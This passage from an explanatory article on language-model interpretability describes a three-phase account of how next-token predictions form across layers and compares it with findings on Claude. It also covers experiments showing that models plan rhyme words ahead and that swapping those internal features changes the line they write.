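In their interpretation, the first phase adds many candidate words in superposition, meaning their directions overlap. The second phase strengthens one candidate relative to the others, and the third writes that candidate in the output layer's coordinates. Additions to the residual stream become up to ten times as long in the third phase and concentrate on fewer directions. Deeper models have a longer second phase, while the other two phases grow slowly or not at all with depth. In Qwen2.5, each extra layer lengthens the second phase by about 0.9 layers.

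The evidence is strongest for the third phase, where the logit lens suddenly starts to work. The evidence for early candidates is weaker. After one layer, a hidden state holds little more than the current token, but that token alone often predicts the next one, as "United" predicts "States". A lens can learn such pairs from the training text even if the model has not yet compared any candidates. The method always produces two boundaries, though the similarity curves fit a single rise and fall well. The researchers didn't intervene on the models, so they can't say whether the phases do what their names suggest.

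In both their account and Anthropic's, the early layers are unreadable with the logit lens, a long middle stretch does most of the computation, and the last layers convert the result into the next token. The boundaries between these stages are at about 20 and 79 percent of the depth in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, and at 38 and 92 percent in Claude. If Claude has more layers, that could explain its shorter final stretch, but then its first stretch should also be shorter, and it is longer.

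In the middle layers, Lombardo and colleagues find candidates for the next token, while Gurnee and colleagues find concepts such as "spider" that the model may never write. Both can be present at once. A tuned lens is trained to predict only the next token, so it would tend to miss such concepts, whereas the Jacobian lens gives more weight to later words.

### Words planned ahead

The middle layers sometimes represent a word long before the model writes it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) showed this with rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

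When the researchers suppressed the unit for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed the units for both words and activated one for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70 percent of the time. The researchers intervened at the line break, so the model had to choose a series of words that led up to the new ending.

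Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of planning with the Jacobian lens. At the start of the line after "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight", and Claude then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning". A feature for a later word can therefore affect the next-token distribution before that word becomes likely. Rhyme leaves unusually few choices for the last word of a line, so these experiments don't show how far ahead models plan in ordinary prose.
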